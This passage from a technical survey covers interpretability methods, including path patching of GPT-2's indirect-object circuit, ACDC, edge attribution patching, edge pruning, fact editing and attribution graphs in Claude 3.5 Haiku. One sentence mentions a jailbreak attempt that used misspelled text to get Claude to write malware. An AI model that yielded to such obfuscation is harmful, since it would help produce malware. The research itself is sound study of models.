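Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component that receives it. Suppose patching head A changes the model's output, and so does patching a later head B. A might affect the model's output only through B, or it might write to that output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two structures, but path patching can, because it changes A's output for only one chosen receiver.

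Wang and colleagues used this procedure to measure how a sending head affects a receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a replacement prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the replacement prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
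3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded value in the receiver. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through them, but routes through MLP layers stay open. A "direct" effect measured this way can therefore differ from the direct effect of an ablation, which is measured with the MLP layers fixed too. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any number of paths.

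### The indirect-object circuit, from the output backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The replacement prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They found it easiest to start at the output and work backwards. At each step, they looked for heads that affect the components already found, then examined where the new heads attend and what they write.

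**Heads that affect the output.** Patching the path from each head to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which are the name movers. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied each head's W_V and W_O matrices, then the unembedding, to the residual stream at a name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower those names' scores.

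**Heads that affect the name movers.** The name movers would copy "John" if they attended to it, so something must direct them to "Mary". Wang and colleagues expected this to happen through the queries at the last position, because the values appeared only to carry the names, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to reflect which name is repeated later. Path patching to the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These attend mainly to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

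These are the four heads that, as described earlier, pass on information about position. They could also tell the name movers to avoid the name "John". To compare the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched all four heads with activations from prompts in which one or both signals had changed. The table gives the resulting logit differences:

| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
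|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Here *position* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *name* takes the same values, or 0 when the name is random. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because lengthening the text before the sentence didn't change the logit difference.

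**Heads that affect the S-inhibition heads.** The S-inhibition heads depend mostly on the values they read at the second "John", and four heads had a significant effect through those values. Two of them, the duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. Reversing the position signal in these four heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John" and very little about the name itself.

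**Heads that affect the induction heads.** Patching the paths to the induction heads' keys identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

The complete circuit has 26 heads, including the backup name movers and three weaker relatives of the duplicate-token and induction heads:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each token which token came before it |
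| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
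| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

These are 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position and include only the positions where it performs its function in the circuit. They then ablated all the other heads, replacing each output with its mean over the prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original difference.

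That figure depends on the MLP layers, all of which the researchers left intact. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little damage, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how heads pass information to one another, but not what the MLP layers contribute. Wang and colleagues also didn't work out how an induction head, which normally helps predict the next token, comes to write a position signal here.

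### Pruning one connection at a time

The search took many rounds of patching and a lot of judgement about what to patch next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. People still have to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure, and interpret the result.

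GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if a head's queries, keys and values are counted as separate inputs, as is usual. Each of these inputs receives an edge from the embedding and from every head and MLP layer in earlier layers. Of the total, 31,320 edges go into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the final output.

ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the embedding:

1. Take a node and one of the edges that enter it.
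2. Replace what this edge carries with its value from the corrupted run. Edges that the algorithm has already removed keep their corrupted values too.
3. Measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If it rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good.
4. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for every earlier node.

On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On other tasks its performance depended heavily on the settings. On two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

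The pruning rule compares each graph with the one just before it, so small increases in divergence can add up. With τ = 0.01, the rule would allow a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.005, for a total increase of 0.5.

ACDC also shares the weakness of corrupting activations in a clean run. In the OR gate, it can remove the edge from A because B is still intact, but then it has to keep the edge from B. The circuit it finds therefore contains only one of the two, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues report that the order affected their results in one case. ACDC also never recovered the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

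### Estimating every patch from a gradient

ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama has 3.88 million edges. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, avoids separate runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges and called this edge attribution patching (EAP).

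Let z_u be what node u writes in the clean run and z′_u what it writes in the corrupted run, and let L be the measure of performance. The score of the edge from u to v is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The gradient is the change in L per small change in what v receives, and the formula uses this rate as if it were constant all the way to the corrupted value. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences, and a single backward pass, the calculation used in training to obtain gradients, gives the gradient for every node. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

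Syed and colleagues compared the methods by how well they recovered circuits people had found by hand. EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks, though not because its estimates were accurate. On a task about Python documentation, its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on the edges that remain.

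A short calculation shows how a gradient can miss an important edge. Suppose an output depends on an activation a as

output = max(0, a − 1)

and patching changes a from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. At a = 0 the output is flat, so the gradient is 0 and EAP predicts 3 · 0 = 0. Starting from the other end does not help, because the gradient at a = 3 is 1, which predicts a change of 3.

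The remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 2/3, and 3 · 2/3 = 2. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea, called integrated gradients, to edges. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions and averages the gradients:

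(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂(input of v), at embeddings x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

Here x is the clean embeddings and x′ is the corrupted ones. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. In the example, with a itself as the input, their five points would be 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the estimate would be 1.8. The points between the prompts also allow KL divergence to be used as the measure. At the clean prompt, the divergence from the clean predictions is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge and EAP would score every edge as 0.

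Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit retains when they corrupt everything outside it. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task. The gap was about 0.1 on the task about years and at least 0.2 on naming the country for a capital. It was largest on choosing the right verb after phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet". On that task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low.

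On the indirect-object task, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by true patching soon passed 0.8. Averaging gradients therefore doesn't fully replace patching. The EAP-IG scores did not consistently have smaller errors than the EAP scores, but they correlated more strongly with the true effects and better identified the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

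### Learning which connections to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge on its own, although the effect of removing an edge often depends on which others remain. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead choose all the edges together. Every edge from node j to node i gets a number m_ji between 0 and 1, and node i receives

Σ_j [ m_ji · z_j + (1 − m_ji) · z′_j ]

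where z_j is what node j writes in the partly corrupted run and z′_j is what it writes on the corrupted prompt. At m_ji = 1 the edge is intact, and at 0 it carries only the corrupted activation. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts these numbers, with one term that keeps the predictions close to the full model's and another that pushes edges towards 0. At the end, each number becomes 0 or 1.

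Bhaskar and colleagues tested edge pruning on the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. On prompts they had not used in the search, it matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. They also used it to find two circuits in CodeLlama, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with worked examples. Each had about 0.04% of the model's edges, or roughly 1,550, and matched the full model on logic puzzles. The smaller circuit shared 62.7% of its edges with the other.

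The main comparison was with ACDC and EAP, not EAP-IG. A flexible enough search trained against the output may also assemble a subgraph that produces the right answers in a way the full model doesn't. Conmy and colleagues saw signs of this with an older method that learns which components to keep. It could partly fit the target behaviour even in control networks that had not learned the task. Because edge pruning favours few edges, it may also keep only one branch of an OR gate.

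The methods differ greatly in cost. The figures below are for one batch of prompt pairs in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 32,491 forward passes, plus one on each prompt |
| ACDC | About the same |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG with five steps | About five times as many as EAP |
| Edge pruning | One forward and one backward pass per training step, plus runs on the corrupted prompts |

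Edge pruning also uses more memory, because it has to store each component's output separately instead of adding all the outputs into one residual stream. But its number of training steps need not grow with the number of edges, which is an advantage over ACDC. On 100,000 indirect-object prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues found it faster than earlier methods.

### The usual choice in 2026

EAP-IG appears to be the usual first choice for large searches in 2026. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it because it can score all components at once, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to decide which part of a model to edit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a correction for a known failure of EAP. The best evidence for preferring it to EAP is still Hanna and colleagues' comparison, which used only one small model.

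Two newer methods may be better. One, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the same difference in activations by a different backward signal, whose total stays constant from layer to layer, and needs only one backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) substituted RelP for integrated gradients in tests on Llama 3.1 models from *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, and reports that it works well for connections between large components.

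*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. The paper reports, for example, that plain attribution patching underestimates the effect of previous-token head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4. It also compares each method's top five heads on the task about years with the top five from true patching:

| Method | First comparison | Second comparison |
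|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 73.0% | 80.0% |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 72.5% | 80.4% |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 83.2% | 79.6% |

The five-step correction clearly helped in one comparison but not in the other. The paper also reports more faithful circuits on most of the *MIB* settings tested, with the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B as the main exception. Both results favouring the newer methods come from papers that advocate those methods, so it is too early to say that either method should replace EAP-IG.

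*CircuitKIT* offers EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC in one library so users can compare the circuits they find. Agreement between EAP and EAP-IG is weak evidence because both rely on gradients. Actually patching each shortlisted edge is a stronger check, and it takes only a few hundred runs for a few hundred edges.

### Finding a fact and editing it

People often hope that finding where a model computes something will tell them where to change it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, the noise-based patching described earlier. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", they added noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", restored the clean activations of one or several neighbouring layers at one token, and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" returned.

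Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model had a large effect at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall facts about the subject. They then changed one weight matrix in such a layer to edit a fact, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their edits often worked, which seemed to confirm their conclusion.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by also editing facts at other layers. If the traced location mattered, an edit should work best at the layers where restoration had the largest effect for that fact. They found practically no relationship between the two. Edits could succeed at layers with little traced effect, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result did. When they varied the editing task, for example by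 erasing a fact instead of replacing it, only one version showed some relationship, and the choice of layer was still the better predictor.

The residual stream probably explains this. If restoring layer 16 at "Tower" brings back "Paris", that layer's output carries enough information for later layers to produce the answer. To make the model output "Rome", an edit only has to add something to the stream that leads later layers to produce "Rome". An edit at layer 10 might do this because what it adds stays in the stream, and an edit at layer 20 might do it by overriding what earlier layers wrote.

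Hase and colleagues' result doesn't refute the tracing, because a layer can help recall a fact without being the best place to change it. But it means that a successful edit is weak evidence for the fact's location. The same applies to methods that use a circuit to choose what to edit, such as the one in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*. To show that the circuit helps, one has to make equally large edits outside it and find that they work less well.

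## Tracing a circuit through learned features

Restoring a few MLP layers at the word "Tower" can bring back the answer "Paris", but the same layers also help with many other facts. A circuit that treats a whole layer as one part, as the indirect-object circuit does, doesn't show which of the layer's neurons matter for the prompt or what they compute. An attention head can also be too coarse a unit, since it may do unrelated jobs on different texts.

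In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from learned features instead. They first train a substitute for the MLP layers that is easier to interpret, then trace how the substitute's features lead to one answer on one prompt. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

### A substitute for the MLP layers

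A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder describes that step by using a few active features to predict the layer's output from its input.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

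a_ℓ = f( W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ )

where f is the same kind of threshold function as in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

Training minimises the squared error ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖², summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it mainly discourages having many features active at once.

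A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) produces shorter circuits because each of its features can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

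| Model | Features in the largest CLT | Active per token | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the original research model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy tokens. The two models' top predictions matched about half the time. Errors in one layer change the next layer's input, so they accumulate with depth.

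Training a CLT also takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 (a data-centre chip) for the 2-billion-parameter version with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with 5 million. Each CLT only needs to be trained once and can then be used on any number of prompts.

### A graph for one prompt

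A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they want to study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and store its attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation. Hold both fixed from then on.
2. At every layer and token, subtract the CLT's prediction from the MLP's real output. Add this difference back as a constant, called an error node.
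3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.

After the second step, the corrected model's output exactly matches the original's. This match is not evidence for the features, because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss.

Fixing the attention weights and divisors makes everything between one feature's output and another's input linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is therefore a simple product:

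A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

Here a_s is the activation of s. The weight w_s→t adds up every route from what s writes to what t reads, whether directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. The edges into t sum to the value that is compared with t's threshold. The result is an attribution graph, which is like the ledger for "Mr Dursley" but has an entry for each feature as well as for the output.

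Consider "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The numbers in this small graph are invented:

| Node | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Texas | The word "Dallas" 3, error 1 |
| Say a capital | The word "capital" 4 |
| Say Austin | Texas 3, say a capital 2, error 1 |
| Output "Austin" | Say Austin 5, "Dallas" 2, Texas 1, error 2 |

We can use the graph to predict the effect of removing the Texas feature. The output loses the feature's direct contribution of 1. "Say Austin" loses half its input, so its contribution falls from 5 to 2.5, provided it stays above its threshold. The total drops from 10 to 6.5.

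A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so it needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues divide the size of each edge by the total size of all edges into the same node, multiply these shares along each path from a node to the output, and add the products. The sum is the node's influence. In the small graph, the word "Dallas" reaches the output directly (0.2), through Texas (3/4 · 1/10 = 0.075), and through Texas and then "say Austin" (3/4 · 3/6 · 5/10 = 0.1875), so its influence is about 0.46. "Capital" has an influence of 0.17, and the three error nodes have a combined influence of 0.37.

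Researchers keep only the most influential nodes and edges in the graph. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the share of inputs it accounts for from 0.87 to 0.70.

What remains is still hard to read, partly because several features often play the same role. In a prompt containing the word "Digital", three features responded to the word in different cases and contexts, and all three passed on the information that it starts with D. The researchers group such features into supernodes by hand, because none of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

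### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the paper's graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". A shortcut also bypasses the Texas step. The model therefore seems to reason in two steps and use a more direct association at the same time.

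After fixing the labels and groups, the researchers intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features lowered the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model give completions that weren't capitals.

For the swap, they built a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features in it. On the original prompt, they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as exchanging "spider" for "ant" with the Jacobian lens, and it is the best evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", replacing the Texas features with California ones should not have produced "Sacramento". Some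 swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed stronger injections.

The method can also reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to test. The model completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break before the second line, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Inhibiting these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only when done at the line break.

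This is good evidence of planning in that couplet. Features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### What the interventions can confirm

Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. Suppose a graph has the path A → B → C → output. Because a CLT feature writes to several layers, Lindsey and colleagues compute the changed MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. If that layer comes just before B, the effect on B comes from the same multiplication that gave the edge from A to B, so it must agree with the graph. Only the effects on C and the output test the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answers.

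The strength of the intervention also matters. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set features to the negative of their original value or lower. Reversing the one feature for saying a word with A in second place barely changed the acronym, but an intervention five times as strong did change it. They suspect that a feature captures only part of its mechanism. That is plausible, but such large changes can also create activations the model never normally produces. The researchers also usually tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

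Ameisen and colleagues ran broader checks on the research model. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence predicted from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also perturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got much worse over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

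### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes.

Error nodes are one reason a graph explains only part of a model's computation. All influence in a graph starts either in the words of the prompt or in an error node. In one example, the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and 61% of the influence started in the prompt and 39% in error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% started in the prompt for the same example. Errors also add up across a graph. In the small Dallas graph, no node gets more than a quarter of its input from an error, yet errors account for 37% of the influence on the output. In one attempt to get Claude to write malware using oddly spelled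 text, nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

Attribution graphs also don't explain why a head attends where it does, because they hold attention weights fixed. To complete the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head finds the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph contains only an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally". Elhage and colleagues' older analysis of heads explains more in this case. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model recognised that option as correct. The interventions can't explain this either, because they also hold attention fixed.

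An extension to attention starts from the fact that a head's score for a pair of positions is a dot product of a query and a key. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σ_s Σ_t (W_Q · s) · (W_K · t)

where s runs over what the features contribute at the position that attends, and t over what they contribute at the position it reads. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one large term should combine "this word is Aunt" with "the word before was Aunt". But with 100 contributions on each side there are 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions, and several heads may share the work. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups, a version of attribution graphs that accounts for attention exists, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models at the time.

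The graphs also show only active features, although the explanation may depend on an inactive one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for well-known people. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan because the "can't answer" features are off, so a graph of active features leaves out part of the explanation. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

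### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder learns to copy an MLP layer's output, but it may do so by a different mechanism than the layer's. Training it to use few active features can cause this, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x and y, and passes each on separately if it is positive. In the training text, one of them is exactly zero and the other lies between 0 and 1, except in a common phrase where both equal 1.

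A transcoder could use one feature for x and another for y, with both active on the phrase. It could also use three features:

| Feature | Reads | Active if | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − y | above 0 | its value to the first output |
| 2 | y − x | above 0 | its value to the second output |
| 3 | x + y | above 1.5 | half its value to both outputs |

This second transcoder also makes no errors on the training text, and only feature 3 is active on the phrase, so it has a lower training loss. But its graph shows one feature for the whole phrase, while the layer handles x and y separately. If we lower y from 1 to 0.4, the layer outputs (1, 0.4) and the transcoder outputs (0.6, 0). Low error on ordinary text doesn't rule out such a mismatch, but we can test for one by changing an activation and comparing the outputs.

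CLTs can also misrepresent the steps a model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about those steps.

Addition is a harder case to judge. On "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The second path includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such lookup features make sense, because no feature that adds up separate inputs from the two numbers can detect their sum in one step. Let its input be g(x) + h(y). Then

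[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

so if the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5.

The interventions partly support this account. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. But inhibiting the "ends in 9" features changed it to 91, when by the same logic it should have been 92.

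Other researchers have evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as they arrange weekdays in a circle. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude in their joint review that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into many separate features. The lookup features may therefore predict the right answers but obscure the simpler structure they belong to. A graph for one sum also can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general, so researchers have to compare many prompts.

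A CLT has weights that hold for every prompt, and using them would avoid this. But with millions of features sharing one residual stream, many pairs of features have large weights even though they are never active together. The green-colour experiments described earlier filtered out such pairs using how often features are active together. This filter misses cases where one feature matters because it always keeps another off.

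### Labels

A graph is only as informative as its node labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human ones more reliable. People still made mistakes, even with addition, where one can check a feature on every possible sum. From example texts alone, they thought the feature for "6 plus 9" represented sums ending in 5. Labels for vaguer topics, such as kinds of harmful request, are probably less accurate.

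Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, though the graphs contained many features they would have labelled "say during". Larger CLTs had narrower features, so training a larger CLT reduces the error but makes this problem worse.

### Replications and tools

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a task that others had already explained. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be completed with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had earlier found individual MLP neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt.

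The CLT's replacement model chose the right token 59% of the time, with 79 features active on average. The features in the graph were sensible but differed from the neurons. The most influential one for the answer "18" favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. A third favoured even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task.

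Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the features. They took the most influential ones on a single prompt with the year 11, which favours features specific to numbers near 11, while Hanna and colleagues had combined many prompts. The replication therefore confirms that CLTs find relevant parts without anyone specifying them in advance, but it doesn't establish that they divide the computation as the model does.

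The joint review reports that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings. Given a Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B also activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, though it uses a shortcut as well. In tests on GPT-2, CLTs generally did better than single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The review recommends training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the rest.

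Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released the Circuit Tracer library, which works with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the non-profit EleutherAI released another, Attribute. The website Neuronpedia hosts transcoders for Circuit Tracer and lets people generate graphs without running a model themselves. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the review.

### Neurons as the units

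Replacing the MLP layers introduces error nodes, requires extra training and risks showing a mechanism the model doesn't use. A circuit made of the model's own neurons has none of these problems. Researchers mostly avoided neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, and superposition, the usual explanation, implies that the mix of features in each polysemantic neuron is arbitrary.

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, setting every neuron below a cut-off to zero and trying many cut-offs. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, finds that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do, and uses neurons for the whole tracing procedure. The two results don't directly conflict, because the second paper compares neurons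 with SAEs rather than transcoders and selects neurons differently. It uses gradients to pick out the neurons that affect the output, whereas a cut-off on activation can remove a neuron that has a small activation but a large effect.

The dispute widened in October 2026 when Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

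Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron in a language model detects "iy" and, by extension, "diy" and "do it yourself", even though the last doesn't contain "iy". Branching groups things because they are related, whereas superposition would group unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time. He blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, he judges 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

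His main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. They count poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, instead of neurons. In many current models the activation is the product of two numbers, so it can take either sign, and each sign can have its own meaning. About 90% of the poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

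News reports compare the 90% with a much lower figure, 1.7%, from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% is for GPT-2 XL, a different and much smaller model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about two percentage points. The criterion for having one meaning matters far more, and the two studies used different criteria.

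Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objects in particular to the essay's criterion for a single meaning, which he thinks is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

The number of meanings a neuron has depends on what counts as a single meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026), an automated labelling system, breaks descriptions of a neuron into separate conditions and clusters them by meaning. Before a final refinement step, it found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who counts clusters would probably give the "do it yourself" neuron two or three meanings, while Cammarata gives it one. Both counts could be correct, so counting meanings is unlikely to settle the argument.

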